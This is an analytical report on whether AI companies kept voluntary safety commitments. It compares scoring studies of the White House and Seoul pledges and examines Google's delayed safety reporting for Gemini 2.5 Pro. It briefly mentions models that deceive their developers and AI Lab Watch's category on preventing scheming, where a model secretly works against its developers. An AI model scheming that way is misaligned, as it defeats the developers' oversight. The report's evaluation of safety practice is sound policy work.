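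In one case the scoring is harsher than the text. The fourth commitment requires a company to set up bounties or prizes for people who report weaknesses, *or* to include its AI systems in an existing bounty programme. The researchers scored each option as a separate indicator, so a company could keep its promise and get only half marks. Inflection earned one point for setting up a new programme but got a zero for not adding AI to an existing one, which it had never had. Eight companies, half of the signatories, had done at least one of the two things, so on a literal reading the average should be 50% instead of 34%.

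### Points for doing nothing

The highest average, 92% for watermarking, is also misleading, because the researchers gave eight of the sixteen companies all four points by default. The commitment covers only audio and images, and those companies' flagship products made neither.

Giving these companies the points makes some sense, because a company that makes no images cannot break a promise to label them. But readers naturally take a high score as a sign of effort, and these companies had done nothing to earn the points. An alternative is to drop the four questions for those companies and score them out of 26. Six of the eight appear below. Palantir and Scale AI are left out because the paper gives conflicting totals for them.

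| Company | Score with default points | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 of 30 (80%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| IBM | 16 of 30 (53%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Nvidia | 15 of 30 (50%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Salesforce | 15 of 30 (50%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Cohere | 13 of 30 (43%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |
| Inflection | 11 of 30 (37%) | 7 of 26 (27%) |

The change hurts low scorers most, because free points made up a larger share of their totals. It also alters the ranking. Adobe, which makes an image generator, earned its four watermarking points by building tools that label content and check where it came from, so its score stays at 37% and it moves from behind Cohere to just ahead. Anthropic's lead over Google almost disappears. Across all sixteen companies, the share of available points earned falls from 53% to 50%.

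### What a zero and a point can prove

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company kept its promise. It does not show that the company broke it. Of the eight commitments, only the sixth, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without producing any public evidence. IBM sells the kind of security services that the third commitment calls for, but it scored zero on protecting weights because it had not clearly disclosed that it used those services for its own models.

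Some companies gave more detail when asked. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done, and it later published their emails. Inflection replied sixteen days after the study's cut-off, saying that it encrypted its model weights and let only authorised staff with extra background checks handle them. Inflection had scored zero out of three for weight security in the study. If it had put the same information on its website a month earlier, it would probably have gained at least one point without changing its practices. Amazon scored zero for outside red-teaming, but Schrantz (2025), replying for the company, described working with other firms on ways to test its Nova models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

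These replies are the companies' own unchecked claims, but so are most of the documents that earned points in the study. Anthropic, for example, earned its point for detecting insider threats with a policy document that indicates such a programme exists but gives outsiders little evidence of whether it works.

Companies can fairly cite secrecy to defend some of their zeros on weight security. But at least one company earned each of the three points with a public statement, so the researchers reasonably argue that the others could probably say as much without putting their weights at risk. This supports criticising companies for saying too little, which is a less serious charge than leaving their models unprotected.

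A company earns a point for doing something that fits a promise, but it might have done the same thing without the promise. For example, all sixteen signatories reported what their models could do, and the researchers note that market forces clearly encourage this. Some of the evidence predates the promises. Salesforce earned its child protection point for joining a task force described in a 2019 document, and two of Meta's points rest on announcements from 2022.

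The researchers suspect that the July 2023 signatories scored higher because the commitments suited the way they already did business. If so, the commitments may have mostly described existing good behaviour rather than caused it. Testing this would require scoring the same companies as of June 2023, before any of them signed, and comparing their progress with that of developers who never signed. The study makes neither comparison, and the researchers do not claim to have measured the effect of the commitments.

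### Earlier checks and the companies' answers

Journalists had already run into the same difficulty. For the first anniversary in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had carried out each commitment. All but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise her findings as progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence on information sharing, outside reporting of vulnerabilities and public reporting. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, a digest of the article, refers to "welcome progress, with big caveats" and doubt about what the commitments had changed. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, another first-anniversary check, found adherence "patchy".

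Heikkilä's finding on red-teaming looks more positive than the 35% average in the later study, but the study also covers companies that signed the commitments later. The seven companies Heikkilä contacted earned 12 of their 21 red-teaming points in the study, or 57%, and the later signatories lowered the average.

As Donald Trump prepared to return to office after the 2024 presidential election, it was unclear which of the sixteen companies still considered their promises binding. Only some said explicitly that they would keep them, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

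The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025) rates companies on the AI Elections Accord, though people sometimes group it with reviews of the White House commitments. Twenty-seven technology companies signed the accord in Munich in February 2024, promising to limit deceptive AI content in elections. The review drew on three chances that companies had to report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website, and the Center's own request, which 12 of the 27 answered. Across the three, companies that reported covered about two-thirds of their eight promises on average.

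The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted what companies said as true, so its ratings, like those in the White House study, partly measure how well a company reports. According to its methods appendix, Google got only a partial rating for public education based on its website update, which mentioned support for "media literacy efforts" in general terms. It got full marks for the same promise based on its letter to Warner, which listed election information panels and €25 million in funding. About two-thirds of the Center's lowest ratings went to companies that had not filed a report.

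The Center handled two problems differently from the White House study. To avoid giving free points, it marked a promise "not applicable" when a company's products gave the company no reasonable way to carry it out. Arm, for example, designs processors and could hardly be expected to have a policy on deceptive election posts. The Center also judged companies more leniently where the accord used loose phrases such as "this might include", and more strictly where the language was binding. This is fair to the companies, but it also means that those who draft a promise loosely will be judged more leniently later.

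The emails the Center collected also show what companies count as compliance with the White House commitments. Google went through all eight promises in order. One of them, to "work toward information sharing," is loose enough to cover very different activities. Under it, Google listed its signature on the Seoul commitments, offering one voluntary promise as evidence that it had kept another. OpenAI listed something much more solid, early access to a version of o1 for the US and British AI safety institutes, but it also listed a day of demos, panel discussions and receptions around the United Nations General Assembly.

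Amazon's answer on security dealt mainly with its customers' data, which it encrypts, and did not mention how the company protects its own model weights from insiders. Eighteen months after promising outside testing, Inflection wrote that it was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models, although an earlier company post had mentioned commissioning outside experts. Palantir pointed out that most of the commitments were meant for companies that develop foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots), which is not its main business. It said it had tried to follow their "spirit" by helping customers test and monitor AI systems.

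Companies had also made such claims in public before the study appeared, and the researchers rejected some of them. Salesforce cited its bounty programme but had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had kept its promise on information sharing by publishing documents about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers gave it credit for those documents under public reporting but counted only non-public information as sharing. Meta's reading is plausible, since publishing a document does share what is in it. The White House wanted companies to warn one another and governments about dangers, but it did not specify that the information had to be non-public.

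### What the researchers recommend

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that want voluntary commitments in future. The first is to word them more precisely, which they argue would not make the text unreadable or rigid. A short public version could keep its plain language, and an appendix could set out details such as how much red-teaming is enough. Such an appendix would have made most of the 117 disagreements between the two scorers easier to resolve, and the drafters would have made the choices that the researchers had to make.

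Second, they recommend writing separate commitments for different kinds of company and naming the companies that each one covers. Palantir's reply is a good argument for this, because a company that mostly helps others use AI could promise to test its customers' systems.

The third is to let the public verify the results. The researchers want companies to publish regular reports in a standard format that match specific actions to specific promises. They praise Anthropic for a web page that does something similar, but note that it does not prove the company met their standard or the White House's. For future election accords, the Brennan Center would go further and have signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, overseen by a board of experts from universities and civil society. Audits would add the most where the least public information exists, as with model weights. A company's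 first public report should also state what it was already doing when it signed, or readers will again be unable to tell which practices are new.

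## Scoring the safety frameworks promised in Seoul

Each signatory's central promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, which is easier to check than most of the White House commitments. Outsiders have since counted and graded the frameworks, and their grades are much lower than those Wang and colleagues gave for the White House commitments.

### Who published a framework

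METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023 and keeps a public list of them. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered all 20 signatories. Twelve had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR put IBM and Samsung in neither group.

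The count had not changed a year later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also counts twelve, and Stelling and colleagues named the same six missing companies when they revised their study in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found in its report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), that Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

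IBM and Samsung are borderline cases in this count. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the companies promised a safety framework "focused on severe risks". IBM published a summary of how it already governs AI, which METR did not regard as a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance instead of in a data centre. Such models are far smaller than the most advanced ones, so the framework probably covers no frontier models, though Samsung could reply that it wrote rules for the AI it makes. Fourteen of the 20 signatories kept the promise if IBM and Samsung count, and 12 if they don't.

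Stelling and colleagues left the question open, listing IBM and Samsung neither among the twelve companies they graded nor among the six that failed to publish. xAI's case is also in some doubt, because it published only a document marked as a draft in February 2025. The final version came out that August, so a very strict reader could call it late.

Seventeen Chinese companies signed similar commitments to develop frameworks, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, but Stelling and colleagues could not find any published frameworks from them.

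### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

Within days of the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It graded the quality of their commitments as written and, where there was evidence, how they had carried them out. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly met every part of the commitment. These included Mistral AI, but also Meta and xAI, which had both published something.

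By METR's count, six of the sixteen original signatories, including IBM and Samsung, had no clear framework. At least four of the ten companies that the Midas Project said fell short had therefore published a framework, but one it considered incomplete. It found every company's risk thresholds vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, but credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

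Some companies also included escape clauses in their frameworks. Meta promised to protect its models against hacking only as far as was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies published their frameworks on time, but documents with such terms may not commit them to much.

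The tracker's author described the grades as "one opinionated take" and asked readers not to take them too seriously. That caution is reasonable for the letter grades, which rest on the judgement of one small advocacy group. But anyone can confirm the finding that several companies had published nothing.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve published frameworks, as they stood in October 2025, in far more detail. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

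SaferAI considered everything a company published for its 2024 ratings. This time its researchers read only the frameworks, because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. Counting everything would also have given an advantage to large companies, which publish more.

The criteria fall into four groups, and each group makes up a quarter of the overall score:

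- **Identification:** how the company finds out what could go wrong, including dangers nobody has listed yet.
- **Analysis:** how much risk the company will accept, and which measurable thresholds follow from that.
- **Treatment:** what safeguards the company will use, and how it will check that they keep working.
- **Governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

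The researchers scored each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework got 0% if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it covered the subject as well as possible. The researchers then weighted the criteria by how important they considered each one.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
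| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
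| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| *Median* | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| *Best practices combined* | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead with only about a third of the available marks. The researchers call their deliberately harsh scale an "aspirational benchmark" and attribute the low scores to how new risk management is in AI, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean it broke two-thirds of its promises. Small gaps between companies also mean little. An earlier version of the study gave Anthropic 35% and the combined best practices 52%, so rescoring could easily reverse Meta's one-point lead over Google.

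The last row of the table combines the highest mark that any company earned on each criterion. A company could score 54% now, three times the median, by adopting all the practices that earned those marks.

The imaginary company is furthest ahead in governance, scoring 75% against a median of 20%. G42 has a formal risk committee of senior managers, and OpenAI and Naver give their boards a clear role in overseeing risk, but most of the other frameworks include neither. Banks and nuclear operators have long had such arrangements, so AI companies could copy them.

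Even a framework that combined the companies' best practices would score only 39% on risk analysis. No company has stated how much harm it would accept and at what probability. The researchers suspect that some of the methods needed do not exist yet.

### How vague wording lost marks

The researchers gave lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", because a framework is supposed to let outsiders know in advance what a company will do. This lowered Google's score in particular. Google wrote that its thresholds marked a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those words, and it scored 10% on describing the risk it would accept. Meta scored 75% on the same criterion because it listed the specific catastrophes it wanted to prevent. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI and co-wrote the study, had said of SaferAI's ratings in July 2025 that Google did some good safety research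 but made few solid commitments.

On some criteria, a company could make up for loose wording by having outsiders check what it did. This is sensible, because a vague promise that an auditor checks may restrain a company more than a firm promise that nobody checks.

The scale has no marks between 25% and 50%, or between 50% and 75%, so a firm promise can get the same mark as a hedged one. Four companies, including OpenAI and xAI, shared the highest mark awarded, 50%, for their policies on stopping development if safeguards proved inadequate. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its highest danger threshold, though its commitment didn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", a promise the researchers called heavily hedged.

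All twelve companies scored 0% on the criterion that asked for a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A company could make this promise immediately, since it requires no new science.

These scores rate the frameworks as written, and a company can write a good framework and ignore it. xAI scored 75% on its commitment to tell the public about risks, and its framework promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The scores also reflect whether a framework had thresholds, not whether those thresholds were low enough to catch a dangerous model in time.

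One researcher proposed the scores for identification, analysis and treatment, another proposed those for governance, and two more reviewed them all. The researchers accept that other scorers might reasonably disagree. But they published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, including the passages each score was based on, so a company can challenge any score.

### The AI Safety Index

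The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their overall safety practices. The Summer 2026 edition of its index, published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparation for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The staff also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

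Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then assigned the grades. Each expert graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far the experts disagreed.

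Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's average of 2.66 was just below the 2.7 for a B-, and xAI's 0.65 was just below the 0.7 for a D-. The institute's report gives OpenAI, which averaged 2.28, a C+ in one passage but a C in the scorecard. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives it a C.

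Only a small part of the Index is about whether companies kept their promises. One of the 37 indicators covers the Seoul commitments directly. It is one of ten in the information-sharing domain, so if the experts weighted all ten equally, it would account for one-sixtieth of a company's overall grade, or less than 2%. Another four indicators, which make up the safety frameworks domain, cover the quality of the documents that companies promised at Seoul. That domain is worth a sixth of the grade, so the five indicators together would account for about 18%.

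Even the Seoul indicator relies partly on what companies say about themselves. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, meaning that most of the policies and safeguards they describe are in operation, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. "Substantially implemented" was one of the answers companies could choose in the survey, and the institute's cited source for Anthropic is the company's own response. A company that was more candid about unfinished work could therefore look worse than a less candid one.

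Other indicators cover subjects that also appear in the White House commitments, such as watermarking, outside testing and rewards for people who report weaknesses. But the experts were grading a company's practices, whether or not it had promised anything. A few indicators have even less to do with keeping promises. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

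As a result, the grades barely distinguish companies that broke their promise from companies that never made one. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and published no framework, while Alibaba Cloud never signed them and has no framework either. Both got a D- for safety frameworks, slightly helped by their dedicated safety teams. Mistral signed and DeepSeek did not, and both got an F. This is reasonable for an index of safety, because a company without a framework is no safer for having never promised one, but it means that an F doesn't prove a company broke a promise.

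Experts could still use their own judgement to take broken promises into account when grading. For example, they criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development, and Axios led its report with that finding.

### Why OpenAI can score 83% or 17%

AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, rates companies on what they do to prevent catastrophes. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic the highest score, 27%, and OpenAI 17%. Risk assessment counted for 27% of the total score. Preventing scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, counted for 21%, and no company scored above 8% in that category.

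The table compares these scores with those from the other schemes for six well-known companies.

| Company | White House promises (evidence to December 2024) | Content of framework (October 2025) | Preventing catastrophes (July 2025) | Safety overall (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 27% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 17% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 21% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | 3% | Not graded |
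| Meta | 67% | 21% | 5% | D+ |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | 3% | F |

OpenAI's scores differ between the columns because the scorers asked different questions and set different standards, as the security scores show. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI two of the three points for protecting model weights, or 67%. Stelling and colleagues gave it 40% for security measures, because its framework described the measures for its "High" danger level in detail but not those for its "Critical" level. AI Lab Watch gave it 0% for preparing for extreme security. These scores could all be right, since a company can restrict access to its weights but have no detailed plan for a more dangerous model and be unready for the most capable attackers.

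The two studies also used different standards. Wang and colleagues often gave a full point for a single constructive step. Stelling and colleagues compared companies with what a mature industry would do, so the same step might earn only 10% or 25% of the marks for a criterion. A company could reach 54% by copying its peers, and OpenAI's 33% is about 61% of that. The 61% is probably a fairer guide to how OpenAI compares with current practice, though it still doesn't show how many promises the company kept.

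The schemes agree more closely on the order of the companies than on their scores. Anthropic comes first or second in all four, and OpenAI is always in the top three. But the schemes are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for part of another domain. Its experts did their own grading, but a gap in the shared evidence could affect more than one set of grades.

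Where the rankings differ, the reason is usually clear. Meta scores one point above Google in Stelling and colleagues' study because its framework makes more explicit commitments. It scores 16 points below Google on AI Lab Watch, which also gives credit for safety research, where Google does much better. The framework scores are more useful for judging whether a company has made firm promises. The study by Wang and colleagues is the closest match for judging whether it has kept its promises to the White House, though it has all the problems that come from their vague wording.

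### Writing for the grader

A company could raise its framework score just by replacing "may" with "will", copying the best passages from competitors' frameworks, and appointing a committee that meets once a year. Stelling and colleagues make this easier by publishing suggestions for every company on every criterion. They acknowledge that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

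Amazon's scores show how much documentation can matter. In the White House study, which used evidence up to December 2024, Amazon earned at most one of the three points for protecting model weights. Its 2025 framework has almost three pages on security and names specific encryption standards. Stelling and colleagues gave it 74% for security measures, the highest mark of the twelve. Amazon may have improved its security in between, but it probably had much of it already because of its huge cloud computing business. The framework let outsiders see that security, which is useful but doesn't in itself make models safer.

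G42's ranking is more awkward because SaferAI helped write the framework it then graded. The framework came third, ahead of those from Google, Meta and Microsoft. The researchers disclosed SaferAI's role, and there is no sign that they marked G42 generously. Advisers would naturally recommend the practices they look for when grading. Still, the result suggests that a company can score well by learning what the grader wants.

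A company outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. Smaller companies may have good ideas that the leaders should adopt. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies without frontier models face less pressure to carry out what they write, so they can more easily make ambitious promises.

Outside checks could show whether a company follows its framework, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as limited so far, partly because there are no standardised external audits. Until there are, a firm promise still has some value, even if the company wrote it to please a grader, because employees and critics can cite it when the company breaks it. They can hardly do that if the company said only that it "may consider" a measure.

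Grades also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues ranked version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy highest, but METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, starting with 3.0 in February 2026. Version 2.2 was therefore no longer in force when the researchers published their revised study.

### Whether grades changed what companies did

There is little evidence so far that grading has improved companies' conduct. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index between December 2025 and July 2026, and the experts praised the added detail in its framework. But the Future of Life Institute noted that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Those deadlines are at least as likely to explain Meta's improvement as its previous D grade.

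Of the eight companies the institute graded both times, only Meta improved. Three kept the same grade and four got a lower one. The comparison is slightly unfair because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some grades. xAI fell from a D to an F and, for the first time since the Index began, did not return the survey.

SaferAI's ratings offer a more direct comparison. In July 2025 it gave xAI 18%. xAI still weakened its promises when it replaced its framework the next month. Stelling and colleagues marked it down for changing "would" to "may" in several places and for dropping a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and xAI ended up with 16%.

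An F from the Midas Project and the embarrassment of appearing on METR's list also did not lead the missing signatories to publish in the following year. The Seoul deadline seems to have had more effect. Companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and METR had all twelve on its list by March. Several companies must therefore have published within weeks of the Paris summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, but a specific task and a date agreed with governments probably prompted many of the others to publish.

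## Did Google break its pledge with Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google published a safety framework before the Seoul deadline, but most of the other Seoul promises apply again each time a company releases a frontier model. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card or any information about safety tests. Journalists and campaigners accused it of breaking its promises, and 60 British lawmakers joined them in August, but Google denied the accusation throughout.

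OpenAI had defended GPT-4.1 by saying that it was not a frontier model. Google could not use this defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it had advertised that the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The commitments clearly covered the model, so the dispute was about what they required Google to do.

### Five months of questions

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune magazine that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted that Google had also not answered questions about whether the British or American safety institute had tested the model.

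On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model card was missing because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google was letting people try the model in a limited way and would publish a card at the full launch. But days earlier Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, as TIME magazine later pointed out.

The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests, according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments, and promised a fuller technical report when the final version was ready. The first card did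 not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added detailed test results and a reference to "third party external testers", but did not name them.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a moratorium on frontier AI development, took up the case. It protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June, and its British branch then organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) came out on 29 August with 60 signatures, since grown to 63, from members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The signatories made three demands:

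1. Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. It should publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. For each release, it should name the government agencies and outside groups that test the model, and say when they do so.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments." The spokesperson added that Google's models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release, though a reader of the spokesperson's statement would naturally assume that the institute had tested it before then. Google named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

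### Did Google assess the model before releasing it?

Under paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, Google committed to assessing the model's risks before deploying it. Google said that it ran internal evaluations before the release, and that an internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviewed results and made release decisions. The paragraph does not require any particular test, so on a generous reading Google kept its promise.

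The case against Google depends on which tests it had run by 25 March. In April the spokesperson mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Judging by Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), these mostly check whether a model breaks content rules, such as those on hate speech and child abuse. Google describes its tests for severe dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, in a separate part of the card. There it writes that evaluations of an older model, Gemini 2.0, gave it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach its danger thresholds. The card also includes results for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, but no date for those tests. Google may therefore have released the model relying on tests of its predecessor.

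To make this kind of inference, Google sets an alert threshold well below each danger threshold. If a model scores below the alert threshold, Google assumes that none of the models it builds before the next round of tests will reach the danger threshold. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 100 and the alert threshold is 70. If the old model scores 60, its successor might pass 70, but Google would not expect it to reach 100.

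Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the danger threshold, so Google can argue that its safety margin worked. Critics can answer that Google promised to assess "that model" before deploying it, and that only tests on the new model could show how much of the margin was gone. The critics' reading of the pledge is more natural, but they cannot show that Google ran the tests late, because it has not published the test dates.

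Paragraph I also covers outside evaluations, and the evidence against Google is stronger here. In its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google says its outside testing programme focused on a version called Preview 05-06, dated 6 May, six weeks after the public release. The testers chose their own methods and had "black-box" access, so they could use the model but not examine its inner workings. They did not test the final version.

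Some outside testing may have happened earlier, but the report makes a thorough programme before March unlikely. This matters most for chemical weapons. According to the model card, the outside testers covered chemistry, but Google's own staff did not run open-ended assessments of chemical risks, in which experts judge a model's longer answers. If the outside testers began in May, nobody had done this kind of assessment when Google released the model to the public.

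Even so, this is probably not a breach. The pledge is only that companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google could decide that none were needed before an experimental release. PauseAI seems to accept that a breach is hard to establish. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing published with the letter, it accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I.

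### Was Google open enough about its tests?

Paragraph VII, on public transparency, makes exceptions for dangerous and commercially sensitive information but sets no deadline. Google published a model card after 22 days, detailed results after 34 days and a technical report in June, so it can argue that it was transparent in stages while it was still changing the model.

But Google did not cite either exception to explain the delay. It said the model was experimental, and the Seoul text has no exception for experimental models. Neither exception would be a good reason to withhold the testers' names either, since Google later gave three of the names to a magazine. Still, the relevant paragraph sets no deadline, so critics who call the delay a breach have to assume one.

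The charge under paragraph VIII is the hardest to answer. Google promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models' risks. In Google's favour, the paragraph does not require names or dates, and a company could read it as asking for one general account of its work with outsiders instead of a new one for each model. Google's technical report gives such an account, describing outside groups that are paid, work independently of Google's own evaluators and hand over their findings and raw data.

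The gap in Google's disclosure concerns governments, the first example listed in paragraph VIII. PauseAI found that Google did not state in any of its reports up to June whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could have met this duty in one sentence, even by admitting that no government had tested the model. Reporters asked Google directly in April, but it did not give TIME an answer until August. The phrase "as appropriate" allows a company to decide against outside tests, but nothing in paragraph VIII allows it to keep that decision secret.

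For public safety, the institute's late access to the model matters more than Google's delay in admitting it. But the delay is the easiest charge to prove, because the drafters made the explanation a duty and left early access to the company's judgement.

### A critic who partly conceded

Google also promised at Seoul to report its models' capabilities publicly, but again set no deadline. The White House commitment on public reports doesn't set one either. In an online debate about the letter, one critic cited the lack of a deadline to argue that Google had not necessarily broken any promise, since it had said it would report and it did.

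Other participants replied that people naturally understand such a promise to mean that the report will come out in time to be useful. One argued that if Google had wanted two months to publish, it should have said so when it signed. The critic is right about the literal wording, but read that way, the promise is almost worthless to users.

The critic also doubted that the release date was the right deadline. Staff might rush their tests to meet it, and much of the danger could come from a company's own use of a model before the public sees it. The critic preferred a deadline of one month after release. Google's first card would have met it, but its detailed results would have been a few days late.

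One of the letter's defenders answered that the late report was not the main complaint, but mattered because it suggested that Google had broken its promise to test the model thoroughly before release. The defender cited PauseAI's analysis of paragraph VIII and Google's admission to TIME about the British institute. The critic then accepted that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5, but added that perhaps these commitments did not matter much.

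That concession is fair, but it covers less than the letter does. The evidence supports a narrower verdict than that of the signatories, who wrote of a "troubling breach of trust" and listed Google among the first to "abandon" the standards. Google probably broke paragraph VIII for about five months. It may also have broken paragraph I, depending on when it ran its tests for severe dangers. It published late on the other two promises, but their wording allowed that.

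### Why campaigners chose Google

Several other companies had disclosed as little or less. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, released in February 2025. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). When the letter came out, xAI had not published any safety report for Grok 4. The critic in the online debate thought Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing such results.

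Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other apparent violations but had focused on Google because it was close by. Google DeepMind is based in London, so British lawmakers have more influence over it than over xAI or Meta. Defenders of the letter also argued that Meta and xAI already had bad reputations on safety, while few people knew about Google's lapse.

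These are sensible reasons for a small group to pick a target, but they have nothing to do with which company behaved worst. Anyone who heard only about the letter could easily have concluded that Google was the least open of the major developers. But the choice of target does not affect whether the accusation was accurate, and a company cannot excuse its silence by pointing to a competitor's.

### What the government did

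Ministers had a chance to judge the case before the letter appeared. In June 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the technology secretary would discuss the Seoul commitments with Google. In July the secretary was asked what assessment had been made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a minister in the department, gave both questions the same answer, as recorded in *Google* (2025) by Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Clark said that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in regular discussions with developers, and welcomed Google's latest safety framework. The recorded July reply contains no assessment of Google's compliance.

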